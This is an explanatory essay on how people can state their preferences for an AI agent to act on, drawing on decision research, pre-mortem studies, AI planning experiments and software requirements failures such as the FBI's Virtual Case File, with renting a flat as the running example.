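Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation* (1991) describes a range in how fully people have worked out what they value. At one end, they already have an answer to every question they might be asked, and a researcher only has to avoid distorting it. At the other, they have a few basic values and must derive the rest, so a new question takes thought and probably help. Most people are somewhere in between, depending on the subject. For example, a renter who has lived on a main road knows how noise affects their sleep, but someone leaving home for the first time has to guess.

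In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) argue that if people build their preferences during the interview, the interviewer should stop trying not to influence them and follow something like a building code, with standards for the process rather than for the answer. Asking the same question in different ways belongs in such a code. If a renter's swing weights imply that quiet is worth £160 a month, but the renter answers a direct question with "£60 at most", the renter has a discrepancy to think about, which averaging the two numbers would hide.

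There are limits to how far people construct their preferences when asked about them. A badly worded question does not make them like high rents. In the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report experiments, including one of their own, that asked people how important each attribute of a product was to them. Most people chose the option predicted by the sum of their own ratings, whether they decided immediately, after deliberating or after a distraction. So the ratings help predict choices, at least within one sitting.

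### When giving reasons makes choices worse

A harsher criticism of forms is that the thinking they require makes people's judgments worse. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that trained experts had ranked from good to bad. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who had.

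The other experiment, in which 243 students chose real courses for the following term, is more like an objective form. Some students analysed their reasons, some rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both exercises moved choices away from the courses that former students had rated highly, which was the expert standard. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, whether or not it matters. They think that rating everything makes the courses look alike, because nearly every course has something to be said for it and judgements move towards the middle.

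Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for jam, since a person loses nothing by liking a jam that experts rate poorly. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged this and measured students' later satisfaction with their choices instead. Forty-three women looked at five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All of them then chose one to take home, unobserved. In the control group, 20 of 21 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who gave reasons. When a researcher telephoned about three weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, based on questions such as whether they had hung the poster up and what price they would sell it for.

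This is the most worrying of the three results for form designers, because it comes close to measuring whether people were better off. The study was small, though, with 40 people reached by telephone. Women who gave reasons and still took a painting were less satisfied than women in the control group who took one, so picking the wrong kind of poster can't fully explain the lower satisfaction.

Newell and Shanks object that most people find it hard to describe a taste, and that participants in the jam study gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, by which time they may have been confusing them. In an early version of the study, five people wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to prove anything. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex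 decisions*, had people give reasons before rating the options in a complex decision and found no significant difference. A related and more famous claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after deliberating, did badly in later tests. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60 per cent picked the best option regardless of how they made the decision.

None of these directly repeats the course experiment, so rating every attribute may still do harm. The harm should be greatest for things that people judge by feel. A renter can safely compare rents and travel times on paper, but "has a nice atmosphere" may be better left off the list of weights and judged at a viewing. Delegation adds a difficulty that the jam studies did not have, because an agent cannot feel what the renter would feel about a flat. If the renter leaves a preference unwritten, the agent has to let them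 choose between shortlisted flats, or that preference will not affect the decision.

### How accurate the weights need to be

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that choosing the right factors and adding them up consistently matters more than getting their weights right. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. Adding up the applicants' measured qualifications with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. Even random weights did better than the committee, provided each had the right sign.

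The flat example shows the same thing. Suppose the renter carelessly puts 0.6 on rent and 0.2 on each of the others, when the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Flat A now scores 0.64 and flat B 0.60, so the renter wrongly chooses A. But the mistake is small, because B scores only 0.03 higher than A by the true weights. Equal weights, which take no thought, would have led the renter to B, so they do slightly better than careless weights in this case.

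Wrong weights change the choice only if the error in comparing two options is larger than the true gap between them, so the loss can never exceed the error. If a renter moves 0.1 of weight from one objective to another, the difference between any two flats' scores changes by at most 0.2, and by that much only if each flat is the best on one of the two objectives and the worst on the other. For flats A and B, the change is 0.07. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's data, students got nearly every revised weight wrong, but using their weights instead of the correct ones changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases.

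However, Dawes was predicting how well students would do, and good students tend to have both good grades and good test scores. When measures rise and fall together, almost any weights give the same order. The objectives in choosing a flat conflict more, since flats on quiet streets near the centre cost more. Once an agent has discarded every flat that is worse than another on all counts, each remaining flat is better than the others on some objectives and worse on others, so the choice depends on the weights.

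The size of the error matters too. Using a weight of 0.6 when the right one is 0.5 does little harm. Using 0.5 for rent when the range calls for 0.20, as with flats C and D, is an error three times as large and causes a loss of 0.27. Renters filling in a form therefore don't need to decide whether quiet deserves 0.2 or 0.25, and their effort should go into the endpoints instead.

### What happened when patients weighed their values

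The largest set of randomised trials on this kind of exercise comes from medicine. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a patient's options, such as surgery or medication, and their likely benefits and harms. Some include a values clarification exercise, in which the patient rates how much each benefit or harm matters, lists pros and cons, or answers trade-off questions. In the version closest to an objective form, software combines the ratings and shows which option fits them best.

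*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 43 randomised trials of values clarification exercises. Patients who did an explicit exercise were 4 percentage points less likely to make choices that conflicted with their stated values (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 6 points). They also felt somewhat less torn about the decision. Exercises that combined patients' ratings by calculation produced the best match between values and choices.

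A match between choice and stated values is a partly circular measure, though, because researchers learn patients' values by asking them. Suppose a patient rates avoiding surgery at 9 out of 10 and then chooses medication. This counts as a match whether avoiding surgery had always mattered that much, the exercise made it seem important, or the patient was already leaning towards medication and chose a rating to justify it. The problem is worst for the exercises that did best, in which software shows patients which option fits their ratings. Taking the software's advice raises the match even if the ratings were careless. An AI agent would get a perfect score just by applying whatever weights it received, including when it rented flat A to the person who wrote 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

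*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the Cochrane review that Stacey, Lewis and colleagues updated in 2024, covers 209 trials with more than 100,000 participants. In the 21 trials that measured it, people who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as people who received usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. The effect is much larger than in the review by Witteman and colleagues, but the comparison is different because these patients received information about their options as well as any exercise. Their knowledge scores rose by about 12 points out of 100. A common measure in this field counts a choice as successful only if the patient also passes a knowledge test, so better information alone can raise the success rate.

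Measuring regret avoids the circularity of judging a choice by the patient's own ratings, because a patient can regret a choice that matched all of them. The Cochrane review found low-certainty evidence that decision aids have little or no effect on regret. A Canadian trial by Feldman-Stewart and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of values clarification exercises by giving 156 men with early prostate cancer the same decision aid, with or without the exercises. The groups reported similar levels of conflict about the decision, but more than a year later, the men who had done the exercises regretted their choice less.

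## Imagining failure in advance

The last question on the flat form is "What could go wrong?", and the renter answered that the listing might be a fake or the street loud at night. In a pre-mortem, planners answer a slightly different question. They assume that the plan has already failed and write down why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out the steps for a project team:

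1. The leader briefs everyone on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
4. Everyone reads out one reason in turn, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list afterwards, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

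Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the exercise, describes a team building software for military planners. One member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting. In the pre-mortem, he pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

### Certainty and permission

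One of the two common explanations of how a pre-mortem might work is that it treats the failure as certain. If a failure is only possible, people can tell themselves that it probably won't happen and stop thinking. Once they accept that it has happened, they only have to explain it, and explaining a definite event may bring more specific causes to mind.

The other explanation is that the exercise gives people permission to criticise. Criticising a plan in front of the boss is risky, but once the boss has declared the plan a failure, people are expected to find fault with it. The laptop story fits this explanation better, because the silent member and the developers had all kept useful knowledge to themselves.

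The difference matters for a form. If pre-mortems work mainly by giving people permission to criticize, most of the benefit would disappear for a renter filling in a form at home, who has no boss to offend. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 43 students do a pre-mortem, either alone or in a group, on a plan to get everyone at a university to change their password within five days. Both versions changed the students' confidence in the plan by about the same amount. That is mildly encouraging for a form, but 43 people are too few to rule out a real difference, and the students had little reason to hold back because the plan wasn't their boss's.

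Some indirect evidence suggests that looking back produces more specific thoughts. In *Prototypical prospection*, Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012) asked 73 people to describe three pizza orders, either past or future. People who described future orders rated them as more alike than the others rated past orders (6.58 against 5.43 on a nine-point scale), and as closer to a typical pizza order. But the people looking back were remembering real orders, while in a pre-mortem people imagine a failure that has not happened. The experiment also varied the tense, not how certain the event was. If real memories make the difference, a form might work better with a question about what went wrong with the last flat.

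### The 30 per cent claim

Klein cites one paper in support of the method, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein writes that when people in their research pictured an event as already over, their ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" rose by 30 per cent. Others have repeated the figure. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper from EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, gives it as an increase of up to 30 per cent in the ability to identify risks.

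*The premortem*, an online chapter, compares Klein's sentence with the original research by Mitchell and colleagues. It reports that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so their paper does not support the word "correctly". In the experiments on objectives by Bond and colleagues, students who saw categories also wrote longer lists, but they missed just as much.

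Later researchers did look at quality. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, cites an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) with 111 auditors from a large accounting firm. A pre-mortem led to more fraud risks being identified, and higher-quality ones, than brainstorming did.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) ran the best test of whether the reasons are correct, which *The premortem* describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either the pre-mortem or brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to take a torpedo that exploded only on contact and give it a proximity fuse, which sets it off near its target. Senior faculty members judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and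 plausible, and suggested more useful changes to the plan.

The torpedo scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious problems, so the judges could compare the teams' answers with those problems. The pre-mortem teams also identified more of them. This is evidence that a pre-mortem can turn up correct reasons, although the 101 people formed only about 20 teams and the known problems came from a single project.

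EFCOG's own data come from 39 pre-mortems at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. They produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 in about three hours. Of the 425 risks that ended up on projects' official registers, 74 per cent came from the pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews of each part of the project. There was no comparison group, and the pre-mortems had the advantage of coming first, before the obvious risks had been listed. The later reviewers worked from guide lists and topic headings, and the risks they added were about as serious as the earlier ones. A form could follow the same order, with an open question about how the task might fail, then a checklist of common failures.

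### Lower confidence

Most experiments on pre-mortems measure confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to judge a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. One group did a pre-mortem, one listed pros and cons, one listed only cons, one wrote a general critique, and a control group did none of these. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan the most, about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence also recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

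Keysor and colleagues got a similar result in another experiment with the password plan. Among 53 students, those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined a success or did an unrelated task.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if confidence was too high. Suppose a renter is 90 per cent sure of being happy with whatever flat the agent rents, and a pre-mortem lowers this to 70 per cent. The new estimate is more accurate only if fewer than 80 in every 100 such renters end up happy, since 80 is halfway between the two figures. The students in the H1N1 experiment only judged the plan, so there was no outcome to show whether they had been overconfident.

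A more accurate estimate helps only if it also changes what the renter does. A worried renter might, for example, insist on approving the lease before the agent signs it. That would prevent some bad leases but lose some good flats to faster tenants. And if writing down solutions restores the renter's confidence, the renter may let the agent sign without approval again before anyone knows whether the solutions work.

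### Performance

Researchers at Michigan Technological University came closer to measuring results in an experiment with army cadets. Small teams completed six unfamiliar field challenges, using a short pre-mortem in half of them and their usual plan check in the other half. *Premortem light* (2016), a talk based on 48 participants, reports that teams using the pre-mortem made better plans, made fewer errors and were less likely to fixate while solving a problem, and that the course took no longer overall. The final analysis, with 52 cadets, again found less fixation and fewer fouls, with no change in planning or execution time.

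Each team served as its own comparison, which makes the result more convincing than it would otherwise be with so few teams. But the cadets carried out their own plans. Klein writes that a pre-mortem also makes people quicker to notice early signs of trouble once the work begins, and some of the cadets' improvement may have come from that. When a renter imagines how a search could fail and then delegates it to an agent, any extra alertness doesn't help the agent unless the renter writes down what to watch for.

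Two more experiments at the same university tested whether the wording matters, comparing the pre-mortem with a request to imagine the worst case. The pre-mortem produced more reasons when 82 people reviewed a complex plan that was new to them, but there was no significant difference when 72 people reviewed their own group's plan for an engineering task. A renter is also reviewing their own plan, so changing "What could go wrong?" to "It went wrong. Why?" may not add much.

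The largest set of studies is less favourable. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in the poster *Problems with Premortems*, describe three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all:

| Task | People | Paid for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting basketball play-offs | 937 | Yes |
| Fantasy football predictions | 708 | Yes |
| Achieving a health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

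People set a prediction or goal. Some then gave at least two reasons for an imagined failure (a pre-mortem), an imagined success or an outcome that could be either, while others did no exercise. Participants could then try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing their prediction. The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but didn't make people more likely to take action. The poster gives no results for how accurate the predictions were or how many people met their goals, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence was more realistic. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) presented the work again under the same title in the *Academy of Management Proceedings*, and no full journal article seems to have followed.

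Gandhi and colleagues also found that people in the pre-mortem group blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, which they call a self-serving bias. That seems a little harsh for basketball, because luck does decide many games, but the bias is a more serious worry for health goals and for forms. A renter may readily write "the landlord pulled out" but not "I set the budget too low for this part of town", although only the second answer would improve the instructions.

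People may fail to act even on causes they control. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, at the start of a year-long video game project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One common reason was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branches, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

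### Turning a failure into an instruction

"The listing is a fake" is a worry, and an agent that reads it on a form still has to work out what to do about it. The renter, or software that processes the form, can turn each imagined failure into something the agent can act on:

| The flat was a mistake because... | Line for the agent |
|---|---|
| The listing was a fake | Pay nothing until somebody has seen the flat and confirmed who owns it |
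| The street was loud at night | Ask a neighbour about noise after 10 pm, and tell me the answer before you sign |
| My office moved across town | Accept only a lease that I can end after six months |
| I disliked the place as soon as I walked in | Find three flats and let me visit them |

A renter who forgot to list quiet as an objective can still mention it by giving noise as an answer to the failure question. In the earlier comparison of two flats, adding quiet changed the choice from flat A to flat B. A failure question may therefore be useful even when it reveals no new risk, because it gives people another way to say what they want.

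Every added line also costs something. A rough way to judge whether one is worth including is

value = p × L × (c₁ − c₀) − k

Here p is the chance that the problem arises, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and k is the cost of the extra check. The agent catches a share c₀ of these problems without the instruction and c₁ with it. Suppose 2 per cent of listings are fakes and each would cost the renter £2,800. If the instruction raises the share of fakes that the agent catches from 30 to 80 per cent, it saves an average of £28 before the cost of checking. If a more careful agent already catches 75 per cent, the same instruction saves only £2.80, and losing one good flat to a quicker tenant could easily cost more. A failure question is therefore most valuable when it brings out a fact about the renter that the agent could not have guessed, such as that their office may move.

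People already sell or share tools for this. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026) describes an add-on that lets an AI agent run a pre-mortem. Each main cause of failure must come with an early warning sign, a remedy, a person responsible and a condition for abandoning the plan. Its anonymous developers acknowledge that all the evidence for the method comes from pre-mortems that people ran without AI agents.

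### Experiments with AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given an AI agent a person's own answers to a failure question and measured the results. In the most similar studies, the AI imagines the failures itself.

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) asked six language models to plan 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. It focused on latent failures, mistakes that don't stop the plan but spoil the result. In one example, a robot slices raw chicken, then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every step works, but the salad is unsafe, and washing the board afterwards won't help. Between 29 and 56 per cent of the models' plans contained a latent failure.

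When Lu and colleagues made the models reason about the state of the kitchen before each action, latent failures fell by up to 72 per cent and irreversible ones by up to 75 per cent, though these are the best results among the models, not averages. They also tried a method closer to the failure question on a form. Each model wrote a plan, then revised it using a checklist that covered food safety, appliances left on, missing steps and similar problems.

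| Model | Plans with a latent failure | After using the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 46% |

The checklist helped two of the models a great deal and the others only slightly. Gemini 3 Flash made more mistakes per plan overall with the checklist than without it (3.01 versus 2.47). The researchers wrote both the checklist and the definitions of the failures they counted, so the experiment tested whether models avoid failures they have been warned about. It shows that some models can use a good list of failures, but not that an ordinary person would write one.

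A vague request to look for problems may do harm. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *PreFlect* that aimless criticism can introduce new errors. Their agent criticises its own plan before acting, so they gave it a short list of planning mistakes drawn from earlier runs, such as failing to check an answer against every condition in the request. On GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks for AI assistants, the agent solved 58 per cent of problems with GPT-4.1 and 59 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than the other agents tested. But it could also revise its plan during the work, so the scores don't isolate the effect of thinking about failure beforehand.

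Other results are discouraging. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) covers four models on problems that took 2 to 30 actions to solve. No prompting strategy helped reliably, and the most expensive ones cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. The agents' most frequent mistake was attempting actions that were impossible at that point, without first using their option to check. The researchers recommend separate software that blocks such actions. For the failures a renter fears most, that may be safer than another line of instructions, because a program that blocks any lease over £1,400 works even if the agent ignores the form.

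## Why written requirements fail in software projects

Software developers have spent decades turning clients' wishes into written instructions for somebody else, and the instructions often turn out to be wrong. A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do or respect, and engineers use the word "elicitation" for getting requirements from a client. Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo, following earlier work by Zowghi and Coulin, describe how a team prepares for elicitation. The team studies the client's business, finds the people and documents that can supply requirements, and chooses representative users and a technique, most often an interview. It then writes the specification that programmers build from, which lists functional requirements (what the software does) and non-functional ones (how fast, secure or reliable it has to be).

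Suppose a letting agency orders a program for booking flat viewings. The specification can go wrong in four ways:

- The agency doesn't know what it needs. Nobody there realises that most people want to book late at night, when the office is empty.
- It knows but doesn't say. Tenants still living in a flat must get a day's notice of a viewing, which is so obvious to the staff that nobody mentions it.
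- The developers misunderstand. The agency calls a flat "available" when it is empty, but the developers think the word means that nobody has rented it yet.
- The agency changes its mind. Halfway through the project, it starts selling houses as well.

A better question might bring out the notice period or the meaning of "available", but nobody will learn about the houses from a question asked at the start of the project.

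### What practitioners report

*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of requirements problems, known as NaPiRE. It collected complete answers from 228 companies in 10 countries, generally from one invited respondent per company. Respondents read a list of 21 problems from earlier research and chose the five most critical in their experience. They also marked any that had been a major cause of project failure.

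| Problem | Companies that put it in their top five | Share of those that blamed it for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 48% | 39% |
| Poor communication with the customer | 41% | 48% |
| Changing goals or requirements | 33% | 51% |
| Requirements too abstract | 33% | 37% |
| Not enough time | 32% | 33% |
| Confusing requirements with familiar solutions | 25% | 18% |
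| Too little support from the customer | 20% | 53% |

Hidden requirements were the most common complaint, but respondents were more likely to blame a failure on changing goals or an unhelpful customer. They seldom blamed the confusion of requirements with solutions, such as asking for a flat "near the centre" when you want a short commute. This confusion may do little harm, or teams that deliver the wrong solution on time may not count the project as a failure.

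When respondents explained the problems in their own words, 18 per cent of the companies mentioned lack of time, 18 per cent inexperienced staff and 14 per cent poorly qualified staff. Only 9 per cent wrote that the customer did not know what they wanted.

All of the respondents were judging their own projects. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not follow up to check the answers. Some of the explanations are circular, since poor communication with the customer appears both as a problem and as a cause of problems. The survey also has no comparison with projects that went well, many of which probably had hidden requirements too.

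The survey's evidence on later harm has the same weakness. Respondents described 87 effects of incomplete requirements, most often delays (10 per cent), rework after release (9 per cent) and poor quality (9 per cent). Of the 56 effects they described for changing goals, 27 per cent were delays. These are opinions about causes, and nobody measured how much time projects lost to a missing requirement. Méndez Fernández and colleagues say that careful evaluations in their field mostly "starve in the future work section of publications".

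### The CHAOS figures

People who write about failed software often quote a more dramatic source, the CHAOS report, which the American consultancy Standish Group published in 1994. Eveleens (2009), in the talk *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures*, gives its results as 16 per cent of projects successful, 53 per cent "challenged" and 31 per cent failed. A critic in Communications of the ACM pointed out that most papers proclaiming a "software crisis" cite this one study.

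Standish counted a project as successful if it finished on time, on budget and with every feature in the original plan. The result therefore depends on the forecast as much as on the work. A program that costs £1 million to build is rated "challenged" if the manager forecast £900,000, but successful if the manager forecast £2 million.

Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) applied the Standish definitions to 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects, and the results did not reflect how those projects had gone. Eveleens and Verhoef conclude that the CHAOS figures are meaningless, because they average forecasts with unknown biases, and that managing by these definitions encourages bad forecasting. The definitions are especially unhelpful for judging requirements, because if the letting agency realises halfway through that it doesn't need a feature and drops it, the project counts as "challenged".

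### Comparing ways to ask

Experiments are more informative than surveys here, because a researcher who knows what the client wants can count how much of it each method brings out. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, started with 564 publications and could use only 26, which contained 30 studies of 43 techniques. An earlier report on this research, *Effectiveness of requirements elicitation techniques*, concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the best methods. Interviews did better than asking users to sort cards, rank items or think aloud.

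Carrizo, Dieste and López confirm in *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations* that structured interviews did better overall than unstructured ones. This result is the most favourable to forms, since a structured interview also follows planned questions. But a form can't notice a puzzled look or a vague answer, as an interviewer can. The experiments also took place in laboratories, and Carrizo and colleagues thought there were too few for a proper statistical summary.

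The reviewers instead compared how many studies pointed each way, which counts a small study as much as a large one. Many of their conclusions depend on two or three studies. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos added 13 studies in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* and had to change four of the earlier conclusions, one of which they dropped. They still found interviews to be the most effective technique in most situations.

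The wording of the questions also affects how many requirements users give. Browne and Rogich (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, tried three sets of prompts on users of a planned application. One set asked who, what, when, where, how and why. Another followed a theory of how people organise knowledge. The third, which they built from their own model of elicitation, produced more requirements than either of the others.

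In *A Theoretically Grounded Approach to Assist Memory Recall During Information Requirements Determination*, Moody, Blanton and Cheney used the cognitive interview, which psychologists developed to help witnesses remember a crime, to gather requirements. With reference librarians, it was more effective and more efficient than a standard requirements interview. A form could do something similar by asking a renter to recall a bad week in their last flat before asking what they want from the next one.

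The most useful recent comparison is Rueda, Panach and Distante (2020), in *Requirements Elicitation Methods based on Interviews in Comparison*. They put 167 students into teams of up to six and had each team interview an instructor who played the client. The teams used one of three methods:

- In unstructured interviews, they asked whatever they liked.
- In Joint Application Design (JAD), each member of the team had a set role in the interview.
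- In paper prototyping, they sketched the program's screens and went through the sketches with the client.

Paper prototypes brought out the most requirements and unstructured interviews the fewest. JAD produced the least repetition but took the longest to write up. Prototypes also seemed to do worst on non-functional requirements, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. That would make sense, because a sketch of a screen doesn't show whether the program is secure. But not every experiment favours structure. Rueda and colleagues mention one by Besrour and colleagues in which ordinary interviews did better than JAD or brainstorming.

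There is less evidence about templates, the method most like a form. Rueda and colleagues describe experiments by Riaz and colleagues in which people used templates for security requirements. The templates made it easier to identify relevant suggestions, but they may have been harder to use for people who lacked security knowledge. Similarly, a renter who has never signed a lease could struggle with a field called "break clause".

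The experiments also cast some doubt on what practitioners say about inexperienced staff. In the earlier review, an analyst's experience did not appear to matter. Aranda and colleagues, whose work Rueda and colleagues summarise, found that knowing the client's field made only a small difference, while training in elicitation helped. (Researchers have since tried training people to write requirements in AI prompts.)

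The instructor who played the client in the students' experiment had a model solution, and so knew what the program should do before the first interview. The researchers judged completeness by comparing each team's document with that solution. The experiment therefore tests how well a team can draw out and understand wishes that already exist, but not what happens when the client hasn't formed them yet. The same limit probably applies to *LLMREI* (2025), a test of GPT-4o chatbots as interviewers in 33 simulated interviews. Nobody built the software specified in Rueda and colleagues' experiment, so it also can't show whether the longer lists would have led to better programs.

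### The Virtual Case File

A specification can be very long and still fail. In June 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to put a web interface on five old investigative applications. After the attacks of 11 September, the FBI decided to replace its obsolete case system with the Virtual Case File. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005), between January and June 2002 FBI staff and contractors worked out the requirements in JAD sessions, the same general method some of the students used.

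The plan covered almost everything agents did with a case. Electronic files would replace paper, with standard fields so that one search could find everything about a case. If a fraud case in New York needed a summons delivered in Philadelphia, the Philadelphia office would open a "child" file linked to the New York "parent". Agents would also be able to store photographs, count arrests and convictions, and request money for an investigation.

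FBI officials believed by November 2002 that they had defined the requirements adequately, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005). IEEE Spectrum (2005) calls the 800-page requirements document deeply flawed. Shortly before the FBI and SAIC agreed on it, an SAIC security expert complained to his supervisor and then on a web discussion board. Two FBI agents visited him, concerned that he had disclosed national security secrets. A pre-mortem might have given him a safer way to raise his concerns.

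Despite those 800 pages, the inspector general listed poorly defined and changing requirements first among the causes of delay. One project manager estimated that the scope of Trilogy, the wider modernisation programme, had grown by about 80 per cent. The manager also blamed delays on extra security requirements added after the discovery that the FBI agent Robert Hanssen was a spy. The FBI disputed this and said the original contract had covered security.

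SAIC delivered the first version in December 2003, and the FBI refused to accept it. The agency managing the contract listed 17 deficiencies, including that a field labelled "State" should read "State/Province/Territory". SAIC replied that some of these were new requests. The agency then divided the 17 deficiencies into 65 issues and ruled that 20 were changes to the requirements and 45 were faults in the system. Even by the government's own count, almost a third of the issues went beyond what it had originally asked for, but better requirements would not have prevented the other 45.

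Engineers who reviewed the design also found 37 basic flaws. One server's backup sat directly beneath it, so a spilt can of soda could have destroyed both. The reviewers thought the FBI had focused too much on what the system should achieve for its users and too little on the engineering. Forms that ask only for goals carry a similar risk, because a good statement of goals can't make up for a delegate who lacks the skill to achieve them.

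The contract had no firm milestones and no penalties for missing them. Fifteen people held key technology posts on Trilogy in about three years. In Route Fifty's *Case management and Carnivore both on life support at FBI* (2005), SAIC says this turnover made it "incredibly challenging" to settle the requirements. In March 2004, FBI staff tested the software by running invented investigations through it, from opening a case to closing it, and found about 400 problems. They did not tell SAIC about them, because they didn't want the contractor to think these were the only ones.

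SAIC wanted another $56.5 million to finish the first version of the FBI's Virtual Case File. The FBI abandoned the project on 8 March 2005, after committing $170 million to it. The project had so many faults that nobody can say how much of that money a better specification would have saved.

### Freezing the answers

The inspector general advised the FBI to freeze the critical requirements before signing another contract. The bureau had recently done this with a smaller system for intelligence reports, which took six months and cost $350,000. The inspector general acknowledged that this system was much simpler, and the FBI had adapted it from one that already worked.

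Freezing requirements can also leave a system out of date. In 2004 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the Virtual Case File. According to the House Appropriations Committee, they noted that its design was well under way before the FBI expanded its intelligence work, so it left out what that work needed. If the FBI had frozen the requirements in 2002 and SAIC had met every one, the system would have served the bureau's earlier work well but not its expanded intelligence work.

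The last part of the project suggests that this risk is real. SAIC then built only the function for sending documents to supervisors for approval. The committee's investigators report that people considered the delivery a complete success, partly because of sound requirements. Yet they also list among the reasons for ending the Virtual Case File that a pilot, apparently of this same function, did not meet users' needs. Stricter management did not solve the problem either. Lerner's *Sentinel or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk* describes how the FBI's next attempt had at least 18 oversight bodies and still went through costly failures.

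When to freeze an answer depends on how hard it would be to change later. SAIC had to rewrite code when the FBI changed its mind. If a renter decides on Wednesday that daylight matters, the agent only has to search again, unless it has already signed a lease. So the renter can fill in the form early but should be able to change most answers until just before the agent signs. The £1,400 ceiling is an exception if it reflects what the renter can afford, because finding an attractive flat at £1,550 doesn't change that.

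### Showing instead of asking

Many developers would reply that clients shouldn't be relied on to answer questions at all. They prefer to build something small, show it to the client and correct it, because people can spot what is missing from something they see more easily than they can describe something that doesn't exist. The success of paper prototypes with the students supports this. An experiment by Brill and colleagues, also summarised by Rueda and colleagues, supports it too. It found that even cheaply made videos could prevent early misunderstandings better than written descriptions of how people would use the software.

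NaPiRE partly supports the argument. Agile companies build software in short cycles and show each version to the client. Changing goals were among the top five problems for large agile companies and for companies of every size that planned the work in advance, but not for small and medium-sized agile companies. But 60 per cent of the small agile companies complained of incomplete or hidden requirements. Companies choose their own methods, so the difference between agile companies and those that planned in advance may come from the kind of project they take on.

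The FBI's Virtual Case File project shows how iteration can go wrong. SAIC, the contractor, complained to Congress that agents kept rejecting what they saw and would know what they wanted only when they saw it (Route Fifty, 2005). Many people find out what they want this way, but it is expensive if every rejected version is working software. The contract reimbursed SAIC's costs, so the FBI paid for each round.

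An AI agent can produce a sketch from a rough specification in minutes. In the flat search, it can get the renter's reactions without building anything. On the first day, before it knows enough to choose a flat, it can show the renter three very different ones and ask what is wrong with each.

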